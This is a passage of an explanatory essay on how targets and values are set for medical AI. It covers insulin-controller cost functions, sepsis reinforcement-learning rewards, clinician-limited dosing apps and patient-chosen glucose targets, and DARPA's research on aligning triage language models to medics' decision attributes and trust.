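Suppose one plan leads to a forecast of 60 and another to 190, with similar doses. Both forecasts miss the range by 10, so if *L* and *H* are both 1, each gets a penalty of 100 and the controller rates the plans about equally. If *L* is 10 and *H* is still 1, the penalty for the forecast of 60 rises to 1,000 and the controller selects the plan that leads to 190.

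| Forecast (mg/dL) | Equal weights | Tenfold weight on lows | Squared distance from 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 190 | 100 | 100 | 4,900 |
| 212 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,464 |

Because the formula squares each miss, a tenfold weight is less cautious than it sounds. To avoid a low of 60, the controller would allow a high of up to about 211, but it would select the low over a high of 212. Without squaring, the same weight would make it allow a high of up to 280.

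The last column of the table shows the effect of replacing the range with a single ideal value. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes a program that suggests extra insulin after meals. It scores each dose by the squared distance of forecast glucose from 120, plus a penalty on the dose. On distance alone, 60 scores better than 190, although most clinicians would consider 60 more urgent. The dose penalty partly offsets this by favouring less insulin.

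The weight on lows, *L*, is a clinical value judgement. Data can show how often a glucose of 60 leads to a seizure and how much a year of readings near 190 harms the eyes, but not how many hours of high glucose a person should accept to avoid one frightening night. An engineer who sets *L* to 10 makes that choice for everyone who wears the pump.

Ozaslan and colleagues build in caution differently, by penalising insulin doses above the pump's programmed background rate with a weight of 6,500 and doses below it with a weight of 100. This asymmetry reflects the greater danger of low blood sugar. It also suits a device that can stop giving insulin but cannot remove what it has delivered.

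A controller can incur a weighted penalty if the rest of the plan is good enough, but it cannot exceed a hard limit, however good the forecast looks. In the controller that Ozaslan and colleagues describe, daytime insulin can never exceed four times the background rate, and a further cap falls as active insulin rises.

The right settings can change with the patient's circumstances. In pregnancy, high glucose also endangers the fetus, and clinical guidance lowers the target range from 70–180 to 63–140. Ozaslan and colleagues therefore lowered the controller's zone and made its response to meals more aggressive. In tests on ten simulated patients, time in the pregnancy range rose from 70.6% to 80.8%. Time below the range rose from 0.5% to 3.5%, close to the guidance's 4% maximum, though the increase was not statistically significant.

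A cost function can also serve patients well on average but fail some of them badly. Zhang and colleagues tested their controller on ten simulated patients, who spent an average of 3.8% of the time below 70. The worst-affected fifth spent 11.0% of the time below 70, rising to 37.4% when 5% of sensor readings were missing at random. The controller already included two protections for such patients. When comparing plans, it simulates several things that could go wrong and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and it penalizes uncertain forecasts. Together, these protections cut time below 70 in the worst-affected fifth by 7.4 percentage points compared with planning for the average outcome.

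In the analysed run, a separate safety layer changed every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.7 units, because the proposals broke fixed limits on dose size or on how fast doses could change. Anyone who read only the cost function would therefore have misunderstood what determined the insulin these simulated patients received.

### Learned rewards in sepsis treatment

A designer who cannot write a good dosing rule can instead define success and let a program work out the rule. In reinforcement learning, a program searches for the actions that earn the highest total reward. Game-playing programs learn by trial and error, but medical researchers cannot let a program experiment freely on people in intensive care, so they usually train it on records of what doctors did and what happened to the patients.

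The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) divided the records of about 17,000 intensive-care stays into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' condition at each step into 750 groups and the treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

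The program gained 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. Suppose that, in one group of patients, 80% survive after one treatment combination and 70% after another. The first combination earns an average of 60 points (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) and the second earns 40, so the program recommends the first. The real calculation also accounts for the treatments that follow.

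On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. When the researchers checked it against records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

Survival is a better proxy than blood pressure because it is much closer to what most patients want. But the program gets the same 100 points for a patient who leaves hospital permanently dependent on a ventilator as for one who returns to work. It also counts survival as a success for someone who would have refused intensive care.

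Critics also question what the program learned from the records, because doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients. If a doctor notices a sign of severe illness at the bedside that never enters the record, the drug may appear to have caused a death that the illness caused. The mortality comparison has the same weakness, because patients whose doses matched the recommendations may have been easier to treat.

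Testing a new policy on old records is also hard. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out that the estimate of a policy's performance may depend on the few patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. If doctors independently had a 30% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, they would agree at ten steps in a row for about 6 patients in a million. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned an optimal treatment.

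A reward based only on survival also leaves out how treatment should proceed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) noticed that such programs could recommend a large jump in vasopressor dose from one step to the next, because they based each dose only on the patient's current condition. Doctors change the dose gradually, since a sudden change can be dangerous. Jia and colleagues redesigned the learning process to discourage abrupt changes, much as the fourth part of the insulin cost function does. The original designers had left this rule out, probably because doctors follow it without stating it.

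Later work has made such omissions easier to find. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked experts to help define four hazards in sepsis treatment. The original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous actions than human doctors had taken for three of the hazards, with no clear difference for the fourth. The team then added penalties for unsafe actions to the reward and retrained the program, which became safer on these measures and performed about as well as before. The penalties only protect patients against hazards that the experts thought to list.

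Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning only to decide when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. The resulting rule would have started the drug in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. Treatment that agreed with the rule was associated with lower mortality. A single decision is easier to test in a trial than a complete treatment policy, but this evidence comes from records, and doctors' care may have differed in other ways when it matched the rule.

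### Limits set by a clinician: UpDoc

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. These patients need frequent dose changes, but they may see a clinician only every three to six months. UpDoc adjusts the dose between visits according to a plan the clinician has written, and no one approves each change. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 and classifies it as a drug dose calculator.

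According to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the app should respond to high glucose, low glucose and related symptoms.

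The summary the company filed with the FDA describes the limits in more detail. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%. The app can raise a dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but it can lower one daily. Repeated reductions prompt the clinician to review the case.

A patient using an insulin-dosing app might start on 20 units, with a blood glucose target of 80–130 mg/dL before breakfast. If his readings stay high, the app can raise the dose to no more than 24 units, and at the next adjustment to no more than 28.8. If he reports a symptom that his treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells him to seek medical attention.

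UpDoc (2026) calls the app the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. The same inputs therefore always produce the same dose.

This prevents a language model from inventing a dose, but the model could still record the wrong facts. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, identifies this as the main remaining risk. If a patient says his glucose was 130 and the app records 230, the algorithm will correctly apply the clinician's rule to the wrong number. Innolitics also notes that the public FDA record names no language model, and that the company's June announcement might refer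 to a different version from the one cleared in December. Steptoe treats the announced and cleared versions as the same product.

The company tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, and the FDA found the software substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing dose calculator. The clearance did not depend on a clinical trial.

However, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version in a small trial, *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*. They randomly assigned 32 adults to usual care or to a program on an Amazon smart speaker that asked for their readings each day and adjusted their insulin under a plan their clinician had chosen. After eight weeks, 81% of the speaker group had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% in usual care. Half the speaker group had reached the right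 dose within 15 days. Mild episodes of low glucose were about equally common, with 11 in the speaker group and 10 in usual care.

The program changed each person's dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. The trial therefore suggests that frequent adjustment under an agreed plan works better than waiting for the next appointment. It is much weaker evidence about UpDoc's language model, because the earlier program followed fixed rules. The trial was also short, relied mostly on self-reported data and included only English speakers. Vakili, the trial's second author, is now UpDoc's chief executive.

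UpDoc's system follows the clinician's written plan, which might not reflect what the patient wants. The manufacturer also has some influence through the defaults. The FDA has already authorised it to change several of these without a new application, including the default glucose goal and the maximum dose a clinician can enter. A clinician who accepts the default goal may believe she chose it when the company did. The company must test such changes and notify users, and the authorisation does not allow it to alter the core dosing logic.

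A newer product leaves even less for the clinician to set. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announces an app that recommends insulin doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians do not need to enter the initial insulin settings or approve each change. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes it as a prescription app, so a clinician still decides whether to prescribe it.

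UpDoc may also become more autonomous. In September 2026, UpDoc announced that ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. A system with wider duties would need more than a glucose target and a maximum dose, and clinicians would find it harder to specify every limit in advance.

### What patients can set for themselves

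People who wear an automated insulin pump can often change its target, but the choice depends on the product.

| System | Glucose targets available to the user (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Standard target fixed at 110; preset modes for sleep (about 112–120) and exercise (140–160) |
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 |
| Omnipod 5 | 110 to 150 in steps of 10, with different targets at different times of day |
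| CamAPS FX | 80 to 198 in steps of 1, for each half-hour of the day |

*The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by two diabetes associations, describes the Control-IQ settings. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* reports that users of the MiniMed 780G can also change how long the algorithm assumes insulin stays active. A shorter time lets it give more insulin sooner. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* describes the Omnipod 5 options, and *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* describes those of CamAPS FX.

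None of these targets directly changes how much weight the controller gives to avoiding low glucose. A higher target makes the controller aim for higher glucose throughout the chosen period, whereas a greater weight would mainly change what it does when it forecasts a low. A patient who wants extra protection against lows may therefore have to accept higher glucose even on nights when she was not at risk.

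When users cannot change a machine's target, some work around it to get the treatment they want. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* describes two pregnant women using Control-IQ, whose fixed glucose target was too high for pregnancy. They needed to override the suggested doses or enter carbohydrates they had not eaten to make the pump deliver more insulin. This brought the pump's dosing closer to their goal, but any made-up carbohydrates stayed in the record that their clinicians would later read.

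Other patients build their own systems with do-it-yourself software such as Loop and AndroidAPS, which runs on a phone and controls a compatible pump. Users can inspect and change the code. Two women in the same pregnancy report used Loop, adjusted it as their insulin needs changed, and spent over 80% of the time in range in every trimester, with few lows. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence from a trial that randomly assigned 97 people to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, the open-source group spent 71.2% of the time in range, compared with 54.5% for the other group. The trial shows that an open-source system can work well, but it did not compare one with a commercial automated system.

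Letting users change the algorithm does not suit everyone, because they can make it dangerous and many don't want to study insulin settings. But clinicians have also worried about giving users too little control. Farrington, Murphy and Hovorka (2020), in *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, interviewed 36 clinicians in England. Some expected automated systems to be too cautious and to prevent users from changing this. Others expected that people who had managed their own diabetes for years would find it hard to hand control to an algorithm.

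People who inject insulin can take a different dose from the one a program recommends. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of a dose calculator that adapted to each user. Participants accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator, and they reduced the recommended doses by more. Their glucose control was no better than with the ordinary calculator. The review suggests that a lack of trust may have limited the benefit. People who feared low blood sugar more than the program's designers did would also reject or reduce the recommended doses.

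### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

An unconscious patient cannot choose a target. If she has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted, but relatives often get this wrong. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined studies that asked patients about imagined medical situations and asked their relatives to predict the answers. The relatives were right 68% of the time.

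Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations. A program would then use a patient's characteristics, such as age and sex, to predict the patient's choice. The prediction might also relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a patient's preferences with a language model trained on her own emails, social-media posts and earlier medical decisions. Such a model could capture values that have little to do with her age or sex.

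Critics of the survey-based predictor object that it treats a person as a member of a group. If 80% of women a patient's age would refuse a ventilator, that does not show that she would refuse it for reasons of her own. These critics hold that respecting her autonomy means acting on her values, and that a correct guess based on other people's answers does not do that. Supporters reply that relatives also guess, often from their own preferences, and that a patient could agree in advance to the use of a predictor.

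The personalised version answers part of this objection but creates other problems. People write emails and posts for friends or employers, and seldom to record how they want to die. Training on private messages also intrudes on the privacy of a patient who can no longer consent. Her family could trust a fluent answer that sounds like her more than its accuracy justifies.

A more basic difficulty is that no one can check the prediction when it matters. Researchers can test a predictor on healthy people's answers to imagined cases, but people's wishes may change once they are ill. A hospital might also welcome a prediction that supports ending expensive care. These problems would be much more serious if a machine used the prediction as a reward and adjusted life support accordingly than if relatives treated it as one piece of evidence that they could reject.

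Researchers who work on triage have a different aim, and measure the values of the medic whose decisions a machine would take over.

### A hard case: higher glucose and a safer night

A woman with type 1 diabetes lives alone. Two years ago, when she still injected insulin, she had a seizure in her sleep from low glucose. She now wears an Omnipod 5 insulin pump and has set its glucose target to 150 mg/dL between 11 at night and 7 in the morning. Her clinic wants her to set it to 110.

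The clinic follows the standard recommendation that a patient's glucose be between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 70% of the time, and below 70 less than 4% of the time. Suppose a patient would spend 75% of the day in range with the lower glucose target. If the higher target puts her above 180 for two extra hours each night, her time in range falls by about eight percentage points, to 67%. The clinic will record that she missed the recommendation, even though she slept without fear of low glucose.

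Other users choose higher targets. In *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, 61% of users chose the lowest available target, 110, while 9% chose one above 130. These figures do not show how many users chose a higher target to avoid low glucose.

The clinic should first find out whether the disagreement is about facts. The patient's seizure happened before she had a pump that could reduce insulin while she slept. She could try a glucose target of 130 mg/dL for two weeks and review the sensor record with her nurse. If she had no lows, she might be willing to try a lower target.

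The patient might see the record, understand the risks and still want 150. The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh a frightening night against a somewhat greater risk of complications years later. She will bear both, so her preference should decide the target. The 70% recommendation is a general guide, and the clinic can record a different target for her without treating it as a failure.

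The cost function can express her preference more precisely. Suppose she would find a low of 60 and a high of 240 equally bad. The high misses the range by 60, for a squared cost of 3,600, and the low misses it by 10, for a squared cost of 100. Lows would therefore need a weight of 36 to make the two costs equal. Her pump doesn't let her set this weight, so she uses the target instead.

There are limits to what she can reasonably choose. Very high glucose with too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and she could not treat that in her sleep. If she became pregnant, the clinic would have a stronger reason to press for a lower target, because her glucose would also affect the fetus.

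## Matching a triage algorithm to a medic's values

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when casualties outnumber medics. Unlike the wearer of an insulin pump, a wounded soldier cannot set a target for the machine, and there is no time to consult relatives. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) therefore uses the medic's values in its research programme In the Moment. Its researchers want to know whether medics more readily hand over hard decisions to an algorithm that decides as they would.

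### Why the programme chose triage

Engineers can check a self-driving car against traffic signs and the rules of the road. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced the programme, contrasts this with decisions on which experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Triage involves many such decisions. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues' *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025) describes how one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. Two good surgeons could rank these patients differently if one focused on the worst injured and the other saved supplies for those more likely to survive.

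Radiologists have a similar problem, because they often disagree about where an organ's edge lies. Researchers judge software that outlines organs by comparing its outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA similarly planned to compare an algorithm's triage decisions with the range of experts' decisions. An algorithm could pass that test by resembling any trusted expert, but through In the Moment, DARPA also wants to know whether it resembles the particular medic who might use it.

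In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), who managed the programme, defines trust for its purposes as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This definition includes any medic who would delegate, whatever her reasons, even if she would do so only because she is overwhelmed.

According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI tests whether people would delegate to them. The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes this phase's aim as delegation with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody supervises individual decisions. An algorithm that directed real care this way would be an autonomous medical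 system, but the programme's experiments have used simulated casualties. DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, calls the technology "super intelligence", although the published experiments use ordinary language models.

### Measuring how a medic decides

Researchers first measure a medic's decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies in how she makes hard choices, by asking what she would do in short scenarios. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes Soar Technology's version. One of its attributes is how strongly someone prioritises saving the most lives. In one scenario, the medic might choose between treating several moderately injured people and using the same supplies on one person close to death. A medic who keeps choosing the group gets a high score. A second attribute, quality of life, is how strongly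 she favours patients likely to function well afterwards.

Because few people choose the same way every time, Cohn and colleagues record the whole distribution of a medic's answers, not only the average. They estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario. That was too many to ask, so they asked fewer and used a statistical method to smooth the answers into a curve.

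They then calculate an alignment score, a number for how closely the algorithm's choices match the medic's on the same kind of case. Cohn and colleagues base it on a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the medic's distribution, *Q* is the algorithm's and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so a lower divergence means closer alignment. For a medic who favours the larger group in 80% of cases, an algorithm that does so in 60% of cases has a divergence of about 0.03. One that does so in only 20% has a divergence of about 0.28.

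Two decision-makers can have the same distribution and still disagree on every case. If a medic favours the larger group in five cases out of ten and the algorithm favours it in the other five, the divergence is zero. The score therefore measures how similar their overall tendencies are, and a medic who looked at the algorithm's ten decisions might not recognise them as her own.

### Setting a language model to a target

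The next step is to make an algorithm decide according to a chosen profile. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 62 triage scenarios for this purpose. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios so that each answer showed a high or low level of one of six attributes.

| Attribute | What someone with a high level does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
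| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable outcome, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients and does not switch to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
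| Utilitarianism | Tries to do the most good for the whole group | 21 |

The attributes can conflict. Hu and colleagues define fairness in a way that rules out valuing people by their past actions, but moral desert requires doing so. A system that copied a medic who scored high on both would have contradictory instructions.

Hu and colleagues adjusted the prompt instead of retraining the language models. They added a definition of the attribute and described how a person with a high or low level of it behaves. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, they also adapted self-consistency, a technique in which the researcher asks repeatedly and takes the most common answer. They asked five times with the desired target and five times with its opposite. An answer gained a point each time the model selected it under the desired target and lost a point each time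 the model selected it under the opposite target.

Subtracting the picks made under the opposite target can correct a model that leans towards one answer whatever the prompt. Suppose the target is high fairness, and the model picks the fair answer twice and the unfair one three times. A simple vote would choose the unfair answer. If the model picks the unfair answer all five times when prompted for low fairness, that answer scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the fair one scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the system chooses the fair answer.

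The table gives accuracy as a percentage, first for high targets and then for low ones, averaged over the six attributes.

| Model | No target | Target in prompt | Target in prompt, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

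A model with no target averages 50% because any answer that is right for a high target is wrong for a low one. Against that baseline, the method worked well for three of the four models and failed for Falcon. Much stronger models than these four now exist. The scenario writers decided which answers were correct and intended the labels to be obvious. High accuracy therefore shows that a model can follow the definition of an attribute, but not that it would decide as a real medic does.

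Kitware's researchers then built software for comparing such systems side by side. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with a scenario in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. With no target, the model treats the thief first, citing his more serious injuries. When the researchers set the target to high moral desert, the same model treats the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

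Setting a target in the prompt raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%, depending on the model. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. Kaleido, a separate model that rates how relevant a value is to each option and whether the option supports it, reached 83%, but it scored 50% on fairness, no better than chance.

Kitware's language model now rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, instead of choosing an option itself. A simple calculation then selects the option closest to the target, which allows targets between high and low. If a medic's score for moral desert is 0.6 and the model rates two options at 0.9 and 0.2, the system selects the first, because it is 0.3 away and the other is 0.4 away. An engineer can also check the ratings to see why the system made its choice.

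### Whether medics trust an algorithm that decides as they would

The programme's early tests gave mixed results. In a pilot study, Smith and colleagues asked 263 people with no medical training to make triage decisions and then rate their trust in an unnamed decision-maker who had faced similar cases. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 in one group of participants and 0.15 in the other. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust where people already agree with the decision, but they found no significant effect of explanations in their statistical model, either alone or combined with agreement.

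Cohn and colleagues tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and found that alignment scores did not significantly predict trust. They concluded that about 12 questions per attribute were too few for a good profile and that participants had found the scenarios unclear. In the next study, they added a standard estimate of how severe each casualty's injuries were, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute of saving the most lives, but not reliably for quality of life.

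The researchers then replaced the fixed scores that experts had assigned to each answer. They had a separate group of people answer both simple trade-off questions and the realistic scenarios, then used the responses to estimate how likely someone with a given attribute level was to choose each answer. When they rescored the same data this way, alignment predicted trust for quality of life too. The new scoring may well be better, but the researchers adopted it after the old one had given a disappointing result, so the finding needs confirmation with new participants.

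*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a 2026 slide presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the largest test on military medics. They recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analysed results from 64. CACI led the evaluation, but the slides also list researchers from Kitware and BBN as co-authors.

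The evaluation covered four attributes:

- merit focus, or how much weight someone gives to a patient's blame for the event
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients from their own military unit
- personal safety, or how far someone protects themselves when treating casualties in danger
- search or stay, or how readily someone leaves current patients to look for others.

After measuring each participant, the researchers showed them decisions from three AIs, one set to the available profile closest to their own, one set to the most distant profile and a baseline with no target. Participants rated their trust in each. Trust rose with alignment (*r* = 0.22 when the AI matched participants on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several).

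The correlation of 0.22 between alignment and trust means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22 squared is 0.048). The rest comes from other things, such as how trusting each medic is in general. If both measures followed bell-shaped distributions, an AI with above-average alignment would receive above-average trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation would probably be weaker among algorithms that differed only as much as ordinary colleagues do, because the researchers deliberately included the least similar AI.

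The delegation results look much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned AI 85% of the time. This met the second-phase target, which Kitware described as raising the figure from 60% to 85%. The odds of preferring the aligned AI also multiplied by 2.75 for each unit of alignment, which would turn an even chance into 73%. The practical importance of this depends on how big a difference one unit represents.

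The 85% and the 5% are compatible because, if most medics trust the aligned AI even slightly more, most will choose it when they have to pick one. The question did not let them keep the decision themselves, as they might in practice. The result shows which of the two algorithms medics prefer, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would delegate to either.

The programme's researchers have also published peer-reviewed papers on alignment and trust, including a short conference paper by Summerville, Marti and colleagues, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (2025). A journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, followed in October 2025. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites the article as evidence that online participants and military triage experts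 are more willing to trust and delegate to AI systems they perceive as making decisions like their own. A medic's perception of similarity may differ from a calculated alignment score, as in the example of ten opposite decisions with identical distributions.

### The British trials

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research body, used DARPA's tools to repeat the approach in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces, reports that medics from 16 Medical Regiment took part. Participants answered triage questions on a computer about merit, affiliation, quality of life and the number of lives saved. They then worked through a mass-casualty incident in virtual reality. Afterward, they reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose attributes either matched theirs or differed, and said whether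 they would delegate to that medic.

The participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Cohn and colleagues also concealed whether the decision-maker was human. This keeps participants' general opinions of machines from affecting the ratings, so any difference in trust must come from the decisions. But the participants may have thought they were judging a human colleague, so the trials cannot show whether medics would knowingly hand triage to an AI. Smith and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on how people respond when they know a machine is involved. In one, people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, while in another they delegated more readily to a machine.

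Accounts of the results differ. Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* mentions early findings that closer alignment could increase confidence in delegating, but gives no figures. Langford, writing in the UK Defence Journal, says only that analysis is continuing. Until the laboratory publishes its data, the British trials add little to the American evidence.

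### Whether the attributes are stable

A profile is useful only if the medic still has the same tendencies when the algorithm acts for her. Cohn and colleagues assume that she does. In their example, a medic who values saving the most lives begins with patients likely to survive, then turns to the most critical ones once enough others are safe. They think her values stay the same even though her behaviour changes. This is plausible, but it makes the assumption hard to test, because if a high score is consistent with both choices, neither choice can show that the score was wrong.

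Better evidence comes from testing whether answers in one setting predict behaviour in another. McVay and colleagues report that medics' answers to the written questions predicted what they did in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated and evacuated casualties and how they responded to a threat. The slides do not include effect sizes. Both tests were also part of a single study, whereas a deployed system might rely on a profile for months.

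Other research gives reasons for doubt. Keswani and colleagues cite studies in which people's moral preferences changed over time, and note that some people discover how they want to decide only as they work through the choices. A medic might also decide differently at a desk than after 20 hours without sleep. If her tired decisions are worse by her own standards, the algorithm should copy her rested ones. Its choices would then differ most from hers when she is tired and most needs help.

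### Whether similarity is a reason to trust

The experiments show that people prefer decision-makers who resemble them, but resemblance does not make a decision-maker trustworthy. Triage involves questions that are partly about values, such as whether to favour the larger group, and questions of fact, such as whether a casualty will bleed to death within ten minutes. A medic who regularly underestimates internal bleeding might feel at ease with an algorithm that does the same, and she would struggle to catch its mistakes.

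The programme replies that value questions have no correct answer against which to measure errors, so resemblance to a trusted expert is the best available standard. This is reasonable when the expert has earned trust through her record. It is weaker when each user gets an algorithm modelled on herself, since an inexperienced medic's algorithm would then reflect her inexperience.

Medics do not seem to require a close match on everything. Keswani and colleagues describe research by Borders and colleagues in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal danger than they did, as long as the level was professionally acceptable. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group. A single overall score that treated equal gaps on personal safety and group affiliation as equally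 serious would hide the fact that medics could tolerate the first and reject the second.

People can also agree on a decision for different reasons. Two medics might both treat a young soldier before an older one, one because the young soldier is more likely to survive and the other because he belongs to her unit. They would choose differently if the older soldier were the one from her unit. Anyone who will not be there to check the next decision therefore has good reason to care about the basis for this one.

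In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of agreement in an online study of 121 people. They measured each person's values with a questionnaire and presented eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. The first recommended what the person's values favoured but gave other reasons, the second appealed to those values but recommended the opposite, and the third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

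When seeking advice, participants most often chose the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 10 points more often than the one that matched only their decision. People asking for advice may want to hear another option. When participants considered new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched both. They also rejected all three advisers more often, 12% of the time for a consultation and 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

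These dilemmas are very different from triage, and the tasks were hypothetical. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so a participant may have disagreed with a recommendation that counted as aligned. Still, the 38% shows that people may not let even an adviser built around their values act, a possibility that a forced choice between two algorithms leaves out.

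Keswani and colleagues asked 150 people in the United States which of three equally accurate AIs they would prefer: one that reasoned as a thoughtful person would, one that reasoned in an unfamiliar way but explained it honestly, or one that could not explain itself. A clear majority preferred the human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including the allocation of medical resources and military targeting. The survey measured what people said they wanted, and few of them are likely to have made such decisions.

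Giving people the reasons they want is harder than giving them the decisions they want. Keswani and colleagues point out that a language model can produce a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. In the 2024 triage system, the explanation came from a randomly selected response among those that gave the winning answer. A medic who read it and agreed would have learned little about what the system would do with the next casualty.

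### Whether a medic's values should decide a patient's care

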